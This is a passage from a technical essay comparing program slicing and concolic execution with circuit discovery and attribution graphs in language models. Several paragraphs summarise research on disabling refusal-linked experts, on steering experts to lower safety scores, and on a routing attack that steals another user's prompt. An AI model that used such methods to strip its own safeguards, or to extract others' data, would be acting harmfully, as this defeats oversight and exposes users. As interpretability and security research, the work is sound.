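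The researchers confirmed the mechanism by activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, or suppressing the "can't answer" features. Either intervention made Haiku claim quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The mechanism may also explain some false answers. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, the model may guess.

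Inactive features outnumber active ones by about 300,000 to 1 at each token, so adding them all would make the graph too large to be useful. Researchers can instead run two contrasting prompts and list the features that are active on only one. The list includes the "can't answer" features, which are active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan, and researchers can then calculate what suppressed them on the Jordan prompt. Similarly, a programmer can run the example program again with `b` = -1 to see line 5 execute.

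A contrast also has the same weakness, since it shows only the differences that the second prompt brings out. Comparing Michael Jordan with an invented athlete won't reveal a feature that would have been active if the question had been in French. Labelling both arms of a branch avoids this problem because the skipped arm can be read in the code and is usually short.

### Experts: real branches inside a network

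Mixture-of-experts models do skip code. In these models, many of the MLP layers consist of separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router uses the residual stream to compute a score for every expert. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k routing, and adds up their outputs, weighted according to the scores.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a softmax over the two selected scores gives the weights:

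| Expert | Score | Output if it runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 20 | skipped |
| 4 | -1.0 | 7 | skipped |

The layer's output is 7.73. Raising expert 3's score to 1.49 doesn't change the output. When the score is just above 1.5, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and the output jumps to 13.78.

Every operation inside an expert is control dependent on the router's choice, by Ferrante and colleagues' definition. Data taint still links the router to the output, because the scores of experts 1 and 2 determine the weights, but it doesn't record how close expert 3 came to being selected. If k were 1 and the selected expert always had a weight of 1, the router would affect the output only through its choice, and data taint would miss that effect.

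With routing, a recorded run lets the analyst rule out parts of the network for a given token. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, 14,848 in all, and each token goes through 8 per layer. The other 97% affect that token's result only by not being chosen. The attention layers still run in full, as does one shared expert in each of these 58 layers.

The list of experts that a token passes through resembles the record of branches taken in a program's run, and several teams have studied whether such paths are meaningful. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared paths for the same text in different languages. The choice of experts depended on the language in the early and late layers, but translations tended to go to the same experts in the middle layers. Models also performed better in languages whose middle-layer paths were closer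 to those for English. Steering the router towards experts often activated for English text in a task raised performance in other languages by 1 to 2%.

Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that ran mainly when the model refused to answer. Switching off the ten most relevant ones, 0.07% of the total, reduced refusals on a set of politically sensitive questions by 52%. Switching off random experts had a smaller and noisier effect. The path through the experts therefore carries information about refusal, but about half of the refusals remained, so other parts of the model must be able to produce them.

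*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz and colleagues, 2025) compares how often each expert runs on pairs of inputs that produce opposite behaviours, much as researchers use contrasting inputs for inactive features. It then forces the experts with the largest differences on or off. Across six models, this raised scores on safety tests by up to 20%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered them by up to 41%. The choice of expert can therefore change what a model does, but explaining why the router made that choice requires tracing its scores back through the earlier layers.

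Routing can create an implicit flow between two people who use the same model. In some designs, each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from all the texts processed together, so one user's text can push out another user's token. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used this to attack a small two-layer model. They recovered another user's entire prompt by observing how their own outputs changed, using about 100 queries per token. The attack resembles the guessing game with "greater" and "smaller". A dependency graph drawn for either text alone would not contain the connection.

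## Extracting the relevant part: program slices and circuits

Analysts can use traced dependencies to discard the parts of a system that do not affect a given output. The remaining part is called a slice in a program and a circuit in a neural network.

### Slicing by reachability

To request a slice, an analyst specifies a slicing criterion, usually a variable at a particular line. Tip (1995), in *Generation of Program Analysis Tools*, uses a program that computes both the sum and the product of the numbers from 1 to `n`, here in slightly different notation:

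```
1   read n
2   i = 1
3   sum = 0
4   product = 1
5   while i is at most n, repeat lines 6 to 8
6       sum = sum + i
7       product = product * i
8       i = i + 1
9   print sum
10  print product
```

Suppose the criterion is the product on line 10. The standard method uses a program dependence graph, which has a node for each statement or condition and an edge for each data or control dependence. The slice contains every node with a path to the criterion. Line 10 reads a value that line 4 or line 7 wrote. Line 7 also reads `i`, which comes from line 2 or 8, and it runs only if the condition on line 5 holds. That condition reads `n` from line 1. The slice therefore consists of lines 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10, and the analyst can ignore the three lines that deal only with the sum.

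This is a static slice, which covers every value of `n`. The criterion for a dynamic slice also includes a specific input, and the slice includes only dependences that occur when the program runs on that input. If `n` is 0, the loop body never runs, so the dynamic slice also leaves out lines 7 and 8.

For the example program with inputs `a` and `b`, the static slice for the output is the whole program, because the dependence graph includes the control dependence that the def-use chains left out. With `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, the dynamic slice contains only lines 1, 3 and 6.

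Static slices of real programs tend to be large. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covers 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines and reports that the average slice contains just under a third of the program, even with the most precise method. Slices grow by 50% if the analysis ignores calling context, because it can then follow a value into a function from one call and out to a different caller.

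Dynamic slices are smaller than static ones, and an analyst can merge the slices from many runs. In *Verifying the Concept of Union Slices on Java Programs*, Szegedi, Gergely and colleagues did this for five programs with 20 to 100 test cases each. The merged slices contained 5 to 20% of the program, compared with 25 to 45% for static slices. They mostly stopped growing once new tests no longer reached new code. Part of the difference must come from false dependencies in the static slices, but some may come from real dependencies that no test triggered, and these measurements can't distinguish the two.

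### Slicing a dense network

Reachability rules out almost no components of a transformer, because every component writes to the residual stream, from which the final output is computed. A useful slice of a network therefore needs a threshold for how much a component must influence the output to be included.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, had the same problem with image classifiers. Their tool, NNSlicer, still works backwards from the output but keeps only the larger contributions. It first runs the network on all the training images and records each neuron's average activation. For a new image, it then looks at how far each neuron deviates from its average, so a neuron that is equally active for every image doesn't count. The contribution of input i to a neuron is

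contribution = C · Δy · w_i · Δx_i

C is the neuron's own contribution to the chosen output, Δy is the neuron's deviation from its average, w_i is the weight of the connection, and Δx_i is the input's deviation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10, which is 5.2 above its average, and its three inputs account for 6, -1 and 0.2 of that difference. NNSlicer discards the smallest inputs as long as their combined effect, divided by the activation, stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it can drop the 0.2, which is 2% of the activation, but it keeps the -1, because dropping both would bring the total to 8%. NNSlicer then keeps only the signs of the remaining inputs, because different operations have different scales. If C is positive, the two inputs count as +1 and -1, but this means that the input that accounts for 6 counts no more than the one that accounts for -1.

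Zhang and colleagues used the slices to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They trained a simple classifier on 10,000 normal images to predict the network's answer from the slice, and raised an alarm whenever the classifier and the network disagreed. The method detected every adversarial image across 17 kinds of attack, and 83% of its alarms were correct, compared with 67% for the closest earlier method. The test paired each adversarial image with its original, so about one normal image in five triggered a false alarm. At that rate, most alarms would be false in settings where attacks are rare.

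Zhang and colleagues also used the slices to shrink the network. They removed the 55% of connections that contributed least to a selected group of classes, and accuracy on those classes stayed around 80% without retraining. This suggests that the removed connections mattered less for those classes. Computing a slice for one image took about 39 seconds on a network with 300,000 parameters and more than nine minutes on one with 11 million, although processing images in batches was over ten times faster.

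### Deleting parts and rerunning the system

Removing a part and running the system again tests more directly whether that part matters. *ORBS* (Binkley, Gold and colleagues, 2014) applies this test to programs. Its method, observation-based slicing, records the values of a chosen variable on a set of test inputs. It then deletes a line of source code, rebuilds the program and reruns the tests. If the values are identical, it keeps the deletion. It repeats this until a complete pass deletes nothing.

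Some lines can only be deleted together, such as those with the opening and closing brackets of a block. So if deleting one line prevents the program from compiling, ORBS tries deleting two consecutive lines, then three. It normally works from the last line to the first, because it can usually delete a definition only after deleting the lines that use it.

The example program with `a` = 3, `b` = 4 and registers starting at zero shows why the order matters. Working upwards, ORBS keeps line 6 but deletes line 5, which this run skips. The branch on line 4 then has nothing to skip, so ORBS deletes it too, followed by line 2. Lines 1, 3 and 6 remain, and a second pass confirms that none of them can be deleted. Working downwards, ORBS tries deleting line 2 while line 5 is still there. Without line 2, `r2` stays at zero, line 5 runs and the output changes to 1, so ORBS rejects the deletion. After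 this first pass it needs two more, one to reach the same slice and one to check it, which makes 14 attempted deletions instead of 9.

ORBS does not use a dependence graph, so missing edges cannot make its slices wrong. It can also slice programs written in several languages, even when some parts are available only as binaries, as long as the lines to delete are in source files. An analyst could apply the same idea to a binary by overwriting instructions with ones that do nothing.

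Researchers first did this kind of work on neural networks largely by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task, which uses the two-name prompts described earlier, is called indirect object identification. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, including the inhibition and mover heads that Merullo and colleagues later examined.

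Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a method called ACDC. Starting from the output, ACDC replaces the value on one edge at a time with the value from a contrasting prompt. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand.

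| | ORBS | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of deletion | Up to three lines | One edge |
| What replaces it | Nothing, so memory keeps its old content | The value from another prompt |
| Test | Recorded values are identical | Output shifts by less than a threshold |
| Usual order | Last line to first | Output to input |
| Measured cost | Almost six hours for two files of the program bash | 55 minutes for GPT-2 small |

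The ORBS figure in the last row comes from Binkley and colleagues, who sliced 10,804 lines of the command-line program bash. This took 42,793 compilations and 5,370 runs. ORBS deleted 87% of the lines without changing any of the 80,425 values that bash's arithmetic tests produced at the chosen point. Binkley and colleagues also added a 1,100-line file that the tests never used, and ORBS kept only six of its lines, because other code referred to them. Later, running several deletions in parallel cut the elapsed time by up to 82%. The ACDC time comes from Seth and colleagues and includes evaluating the circuit. Attribution patching took about one minute in the same test.

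ORBS can require identical values, but a threshold of zero would keep nearly every edge of a network. With a higher threshold, small shifts can add up. If 200 deletions each shift the output by 0.009 in the same direction, a threshold of 0.01 applied to each deletion separately allows them all, and the final circuit's output is off by 1.8. Seth and colleagues describe a version of the rule that keeps the output within a fixed distance of the complete model's output. This prevents the drift, but early deletions can use up the allowed distance, so the method has to keep edges that matter less.

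### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a system returns the larger of two inputs, `x` and `y`, both of which are 5. Removing an input sets it to 0:

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Only x | 5 |
| Only y | 5 |
| Both | 0 |

When either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, ORBS and ACDC remove whichever they try first and then have to keep the other. The result reproduces the output, but a reader may conclude that only the remaining input mattered, even though trying them in the opposite order would have kept the other one.

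A method that tests each part separately makes a worse mistake. It finds that neither input has an effect, so it discards both and the output becomes 0. An older method called Critical Slicing works this way, deleting each line on its own and leaving out every line whose deletion changed nothing. When Binkley and colleagues tried it on 37 criteria, 26 of the slices either failed to compile or produced wrong values. One of their example programs sets `a` and `b` to 1 and divides 5 by their sum. It still works if either assignment is deleted alone, but it divides by zero if both are deleted.

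Attribution patching also gives each edge a separate score, so a circuit made from the highest-scoring edges can fail in the same way. One remedy is to start with everything removed and put parts back. In the example, restoring either `x` or `y` raises the output from 0 to 5, so both appear important. But if the system returns the smaller of the two inputs, restoring only one leaves the output at 0, and neither appears to matter. A researcher who suspects redundancy therefore has to test combinations, and with 156 components there are already 12,090 pairs.

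A network may also compensate for the removal of a component, which researchers call self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues saw this when they removed the name mover heads from their circuit. The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name mover heads, took over.

Self-repair can hide a component's contribution. Suppose component A normally adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and component B adds 5 minus whatever A added, so B normally adds nothing. If a researcher removes A, B adds 5 and the total doesn't change. Activation patching then gives A an effect of zero, although A supplied the entire score in the original run. If the researcher holds B at its recorded value of 0, removing A lowers the score by 5. Kamath and colleagues used a similar control in the Aunt Sally experiment when they held the attention of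 the remaining heads fixed.

Ordinary programs can compensate too, but usually because a programmer planned for it. A web server might read a port number from a settings file and use 80 if it finds none. If the file also sets the port to 80, ORBS can delete the line that reads it, and the slice then omits a setting that matters. A second test with a different port number would prevent this mistake. Nobody wrote the fallback in a neural network, so researchers may not know which second test to run.

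### What takes the place of a deleted part

When ORBS deletes an assignment, the program uses whatever value is already in the variable's memory, so ORBS will delete `a = 0` if the memory for `a` happens to contain zero. The example program has this problem when `b` is -1. ORBS first reduces it to line 5, which sets `r3` to 0, and line 6, which is `out = r3 + 1`. If `r3` starts at zero, the next pass deletes line 5 as well.

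*Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing* (Binkley and Moonen, 2022) describes a less obvious case, in which one function stores 42 in a local variable and returns it, and a second function then does the same. Because the second function often reuses the first one's memory, its variable may already contain 42. ORBS can then delete the second function's assignment, although the result depends on it.

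Binkley and Moonen studied how often such accidents matter by slicing 69 C programs with three compilers or runtime environments and their combinations. After they removed unreliable slices and those with inadequate tests, about a third of the comparisons between setups gave different slices. They suggest accepting a deletion only if the program behaves the same in several environments, since an accident in one is unlikely to occur in all. This made the slices more consistent and usually larger.

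In networks, researchers choose the replacement value, and the same edge can pass or fail depending on that choice. The example network returns 6.89 when `a` is 3 and `b` is 4. Replacing `b` gives these results:

| Replacement for b | Output | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3, from a similar input | 6.72 | 0.2 |
| 1, as an average | 5.39 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.9 |
| -1, from a contrasting input | 2.61 | 4.3 |

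With a threshold of 1, a researcher would remove `b` in the first case and keep it in the other three. Zero opens the gate halfway here, so it isn't a neutral choice. A zero may also never have occurred at that point during training, so the resulting behaviour may be weak evidence of how the model normally operates. A value from another prompt is more realistic, but the test then detects only what differs between the two prompts.

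The choice also affects how researchers judge a finished circuit. They keep the circuit, replace everything outside it, and calculate its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's result - contrast result) / (full model's result - contrast result)

The contrast result is the full model's score on the contrasting prompt. If the model scores 3 on the original prompt and -2 on the contrasting one, a circuit that scores 2 has a faithfulness of 4/5, or 0.8.

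Seth and colleagues calculated this score for circuits in six models, both with replacement values from the contrasting prompt and with zeros. All the circuits scored at least 0.91 with values from the contrasting prompt, but the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 with zeros. On the two-name task, the circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2 would seem about equally good to a researcher who used only the first method, since they scored 1.00 and 0.98. With zeros, the Gemma-2-2B circuit scored 0.24 and the Phi-2 circuit scored 1.00.

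Their most striking example is a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. When values outside the circuit were replaced with those from harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests, which shows that it carries much of the information that separates the two. When the values outside were set to zero instead, the tendency to refuse harmful requests fell below the full model's tendency to refuse harmless ones, which shows that the circuit needs normal activity in the rest of the model to refuse.

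### What a good faithfulness score shows

A circuit with a high score can reproduce the measured behaviour on the tested prompts when the rest of the network is set to the chosen replacement values. Other circuits may do equally well. Similarly, Tip notes that a program can have several minimal slices for the same criterion.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares circuit discovery methods on a fixed set of tasks. According to *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), the most effective method on MIB was EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients between two prompts. Such a ranking can depend on the replacement value. Seth and colleagues cite work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders in which changing that value reversed the order of the methods.

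Seth and colleagues compared six methods on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. The table gives both faithfulness scores, the number of heads from a standard list of 15 that were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components, and the time for discovery and evaluation:

| Method | Values from other prompt | Zeros | Known heads | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
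| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

EAP-GP averages gradients along a path that adapts to the model. IBCircuit trains a mask that switches components off, and CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part. CD-T produced one of the most faithful circuits, but none of its 15 top-ranked components were known heads, and 12 were MLP layers. The circuit's faithfulness therefore did not show which components CD-T ranked highest.

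ACDC's poor result probably understates how well its search works. The comparison required circuits of a fixed size, whereas ACDC's search normally determines how many edges to keep. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores to this mismatch.

The circuits in these tests were also very large. The methods removed only 30% of the components, leaving 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B, for example. This makes it less surprising that the circuits could do what the whole model does. Their stability is also less surprising. Circuits that Seth and colleagues found from different samples of prompts overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 (shared components divided by components in either circuit), but two random selections of 70% would already overlap by about 0.54. A better sign is that every circuit outperformed a random one of the same size, although by a factor of only 1.2 for Gemma on the two-name task.

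Faithfulness is also a poor guide to what happens when somebody uses a circuit to change the model. For each of ten methods, Seth and colleagues removed the 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that the method ranked lowest, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. Methods with more faithful circuits tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of -0.78 when faithfulness was measured with values from another prompt. This correlation comes from one model and one task, and its sign changed on other tasks, so it doesn't show that faithful circuits are generally worse for pruning. Anybody who wants to prune a model should therefore measure the pruned model directly.

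### Circuits for a single prompt

Most of these circuits describe how a model does a task and are found by averaging over many prompts. Wu and Barez instead look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, and their questions include multiple-choice ones from the knowledge test MMLU. The usual faithfulness score is unreliable here because it divides by the difference between the model's results on the original and contrasting prompts, which can be tiny.

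In one case, the full model scored -0.04, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong answers. It scored -0.16 on the contrasting prompt, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives more than 2, as if the circuit had recovered over 200% of the model's behaviour. Wu and Barez therefore measure how far the circuit is from the model:

score = 1 - |model - circuit| / |model - contrast|

Negative results count as 0. The example circuit's result differs from the model's by 0.14, which is more than the difference of 0.12 between the two prompts, so the circuit scores 0. The new formula also penalises a circuit that performs better than the model, which is sensible if the purpose is to explain what the model does.

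Existing methods did badly on single prompts. On questions about astronomy, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before its circuits outperformed random ones. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to scoring edges separately, which ignores combined effects, as in the example with two inputs of 5. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but isn't possible when studying a single prompt.

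They noticed that the edge scores from a paraphrase sometimes gave a better circuit for the original question than the question's own scores did. Their method therefore generates nine paraphrases, builds a circuit from each of them and one from the original, tests all ten on the original question and keeps the best. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, the circuits for MMLU questions scored about 0.6 on average. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed around 200,000 edges to reach that score.

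Picking the best of ten circuits by score makes a high score less convincing, because one of them may match the model by luck. Wu and Barez provide some evidence against luck as the explanation. For one two-name prompt in GPT-2 small, they found 66 edges that were in the 500-edge circuits from all the different versions. Even two random sets of 500 edges would share only about eight.

They also tested 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured a gender stereotype. Switching off the gender-related features in the best-scoring circuit reduced the bias, measured as a difference in the model's scores, by an average of 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the worst-scoring circuit. The better circuits led researchers to features with more influence on the answer, which luck alone would not explain. But a score of 0.6 leaves a good part of the model's behaviour on a typical MMLU question unexplained.

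### From tested prompts to guarantees

A slice from ORBS is correct for the inputs in its test suite, and a circuit's faithfulness score applies to the prompts researchers used. To estimate how a circuit performs on other prompts of the same kind, they can test the finished circuit on new ones. If it succeeds on all of 300 randomly chosen prompts, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts. The prompts used to find the circuit don't count towards the 300, because the circuit was chosen to fit them.

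A proof can cover every input in a given range. Suppose that in the example network `a` is between -3 and 3, and `b` is at most -10. The term 2a · s(b) is then always within 0.0003 of zero, so a circuit that always returns 1 is accurate to within 0.0003 on all these inputs. If `b` can be as high as -1, the maximum error rises to 1.61, and the circuit is no longer a good substitute for the network.

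This calculation is called interval analysis. In a larger network, an analyst can calculate the possible range of every value layer by layer, but the ranges tend to widen, partly because the method ignores relations between values. For example, it can produce a range of nonzero width for `x - x`, which is always 0. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that most methods for proving properties of networks, including interval analysis, could not handle large models.

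## Following a single run: concolic execution and attribution graphs

A slice or a circuit lists the parts of a system that mattered. An analyst can see how those parts produced a particular output by rewriting the run as a formula in terms of its input. Program analysts do this with concolic execution, and interpretability researchers do something similar with attribution graphs. The two methods differ mainly in what analysts can learn about other inputs from the formulas.

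### Concolic execution

"Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". A concolic tool runs the program on a real input and keeps a formula next to each value. At every branch that depends on the input, it also records the condition that sent execution one way rather than the other. For the example program with `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, the record looks like this:

| Line | Concrete result | Formula | Condition |
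|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 = 3 | a | |
| 2 | r2 = 4 | b | |
| 3 | r3 = 6 | 2a | |
| 4 | skips line 5 | | b is positive |
| 6 | out = 7 | 2a + 1 | |

The recorded conditions together form the path condition. Every input that satisfies it follows the same path, so the output is exactly 2a + 1 for every positive `b`, provided the numbers fit in the registers. `b` appears in the condition but not in the formula, so the record includes its influence, which data taint missed on this run.

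To find another path, the tool negates the condition and gives "b is zero or less" to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The solver might return `b` = 0. The second run executes line 5, and its formula is 1. Together, the two path conditions cover all inputs, so the analysis is complete after two runs.

When a run passes through several branches, the tool keeps the conditions up to some point and negates the next one. Suppose a run records that `b` is positive and then that `a` is less than 10. Keeping the first condition and negating the second might give `b` = 4 and `a` = 10, an input that follows the old path to the second branch and then goes the other way. Sometimes the solver proves that no such input exists. For example, it would prove that no input can follow the earlier def-use chain from a write that requires a positive `b`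 to a read that requires a negative one, so the analyst can delete that chain.

Concrete values help when a formula is too hard for the solver. Suppose a branch tests whether `a` equals a cryptographic hash of `b`, a number from which nobody can practically recover `b`. If `b` is 4 in the run and its hash is 9183, the tool can keep `b` at 4 and set `a` to 9183 to reach the other side of the branch. The resulting path condition covers fewer inputs because it requires `b` to be 4.

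### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph also starts from one run, but a transformer's MLP layers are not linear and their neurons are often hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore work with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, the network they trained to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. Its activation equals the reading, or zero if the reading is below a threshold. The feature contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer, with a separate learned direction for each layer. Training brings the sum of these contributions close to the real MLP outputs and penalizes active features. In the simpler per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to its own layer.

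Training takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the features gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test used tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

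To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term to this copy at each layer and token, equal to the part of the real MLP output that the features failed to reproduce. If the real output is 5 along some direction and the features supply 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The corrected copy matches the original model exactly on this prompt. They then fix the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their recorded values, which makes every route from one feature to the next linear.

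The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later node t is

edge = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st is the change in the input to t for each unit of a_s, added up over all linear routes. Suppose s has an activation of 4 at an earlier token. One head gives that token an attention weight of 0.6 and passes on 0.5 per unit to t, which contributes 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. A second head has an attention weight of 0.1 and passes on -1 per unit, which contributes -0.4. The edge is therefore 0.8. All the edges into a feature add up to its reading before the threshold. One backward pass gives every edge into a node, so the work grows with the number of active features, not with the number of pairs.

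Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influences are the entries of

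B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I - A)⁻¹ - I.

Suppose the output receives 3 from X and -1 from Y, and Y receives 2 each from X and Z. The scaled edges into the output are 0.75 and 0.25, and those into Y are both 0.5. X then has an influence of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, while Y has 0.25 and Z has 0.125. Y's influence is positive even though Y lowers the output, because the score used for pruning measures only importance.

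By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

One prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the pruned graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote their first letters, which lead to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one word, the features for its letter weakened too. "National" has little influence in the graph, probably because it acts mainly through the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed.

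### Where the formula holds

When `a` is 3 and `b` is 4, the gate in the example network has a recorded value of 0.982. Fixing the gate at that value gives the formula 1 + 1.96a, which is exact for every `a` as long as `b` stays at 4. If `b` is 1 and `a` is 3, the formula still gives 6.89, but the true output is 5.39.

The program's formula, 2a + 1, also gives wrong answers for some values of `b`, but its path condition identifies those values in advance. The linearized formula, 1 + 1.96a, has no such boundary, so an analyst who has only that formula cannot tell that `b` matters or how far it can move.

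For such a small network, we can work out a boundary from the full formula. With `a` = 3, the error stays below 0.1 when `b` is between about 3.3 and 6.6. With `a` = 30, that range shrinks to between 3.9 and 4.1. The boundary therefore depends on the other input and on how much error the analyst accepts, whereas a path condition depends on neither.

Networks built only from linear layers and ReLUs are an intermediate case. As *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, an input determines which ReLUs are on. This activation pattern works as a path condition, because the network is linear (up to a constant) for all inputs that share it. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) works through a network that computes x₁ - x₂ and x₂ - x₁ and applies a ReLU to each. The input (1, 0) turns the first ReLU on and the second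 off, as does any input where x₁ is larger than x₂, so the two values are x₁ - x₂ and 0. If the output is their sum, it equals x₁ - x₂ under this condition and x₂ - x₁ under its negation. The two formulas cover all inputs, just as in the program.

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) translates ReLU networks into ordinary programs so that a solver can look for new test inputs. It notes that networks with thousands of neurons were far beyond the symbolic tools of the time. A network with 30 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰ activation patterns, or about a billion.

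Transformers have a further problem, since attention, normalization and smooth gates have no points where they switch from one linear formula to another. The transcoder's features have thresholds, so a researcher could write a path condition for the corrected replacement model. But that condition would not limit the errors from fixing the attention weights or treating the error terms as constants.

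### Exact linear forms

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) avoids error terms by working with the model's own MLP layers. The method fixes the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the non-linear factor in each gate. In models without constant terms, the output vector is then the sum of each input token's embedding multiplied by its own matrix. In several model families, this sum reproduces the real output with a relative error of about one in a million.

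An ordinary gradient doesn't have this property. In the example network at `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 1 + 1.96 × 3 + 0.106 × 4 = 7.32, while the fixed gate gives the correct 6.89. But the gradient predicts small changes better. If `b` falls to 3.9, the output falls by 0.011, as the gradient predicts, while the formula with the fixed gate predicts no change. Golden likewise notes that the matrices are accurate only at the exact input and become very different a short distance away.

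Exactly matching the output on one input is weak evidence that a formula explains anything. The formula 0.827a + 1.103b also gives 6.89 for `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, and we can construct one like it for any nonzero input and any output, however the system computes the output. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions in later layers correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

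The same caution applies to attribution graphs. Their error terms guarantee the right output, so researchers have to test them in other ways.

### How well the graphs match the model

One test is how much of the graph consists of error terms. The completeness score is the share of influence entering the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. If 80% of the influence at every step came from features or tokens, only 0.8³, or 51%, would remain after three steps.

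Ameisen and colleagues illustrate these measures with graphs for the 18-layer model, using one prompt for path length and another for the two scores:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Cross-layer graphs are easier to read because their paths are shorter. But even in the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence on the output starts in error terms. Nothing leads into an error term, so the trace ends there. In an extreme case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

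They also tested whether the edges predict what happens inside the real model. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects, which is fairly good. Part of this agreement is expected because, with attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the weights. The experiments are more informative about longer chains, where suppressing one feature should weaken a second and thereby a third.

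The graphs also do worst on longer chains. The researchers made the same small changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalization is part of the cause.

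Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, which is another sign that pieces are missing. The researchers had to set the feature to a negative multiple of its original value, perhaps because other features or the error terms carried some of the same information.

### Replications

Several groups have since built their own attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and four other organizations, review this work and find that it reproduces many of the original results. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for example, Gemma-2 2B first activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. With the open software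 library *CLT-Forge* (2026), replacement scores reach about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

The method also works on other kinds of transformer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same construction, with per-layer transcoders, to models that process images and text. For an image classifier, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stays close to the original when transcoders replace only late MLP layers, but drops when they replace every layer at every position. The drop fits the finding that errors accumulate.

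### Right outputs by the wrong route

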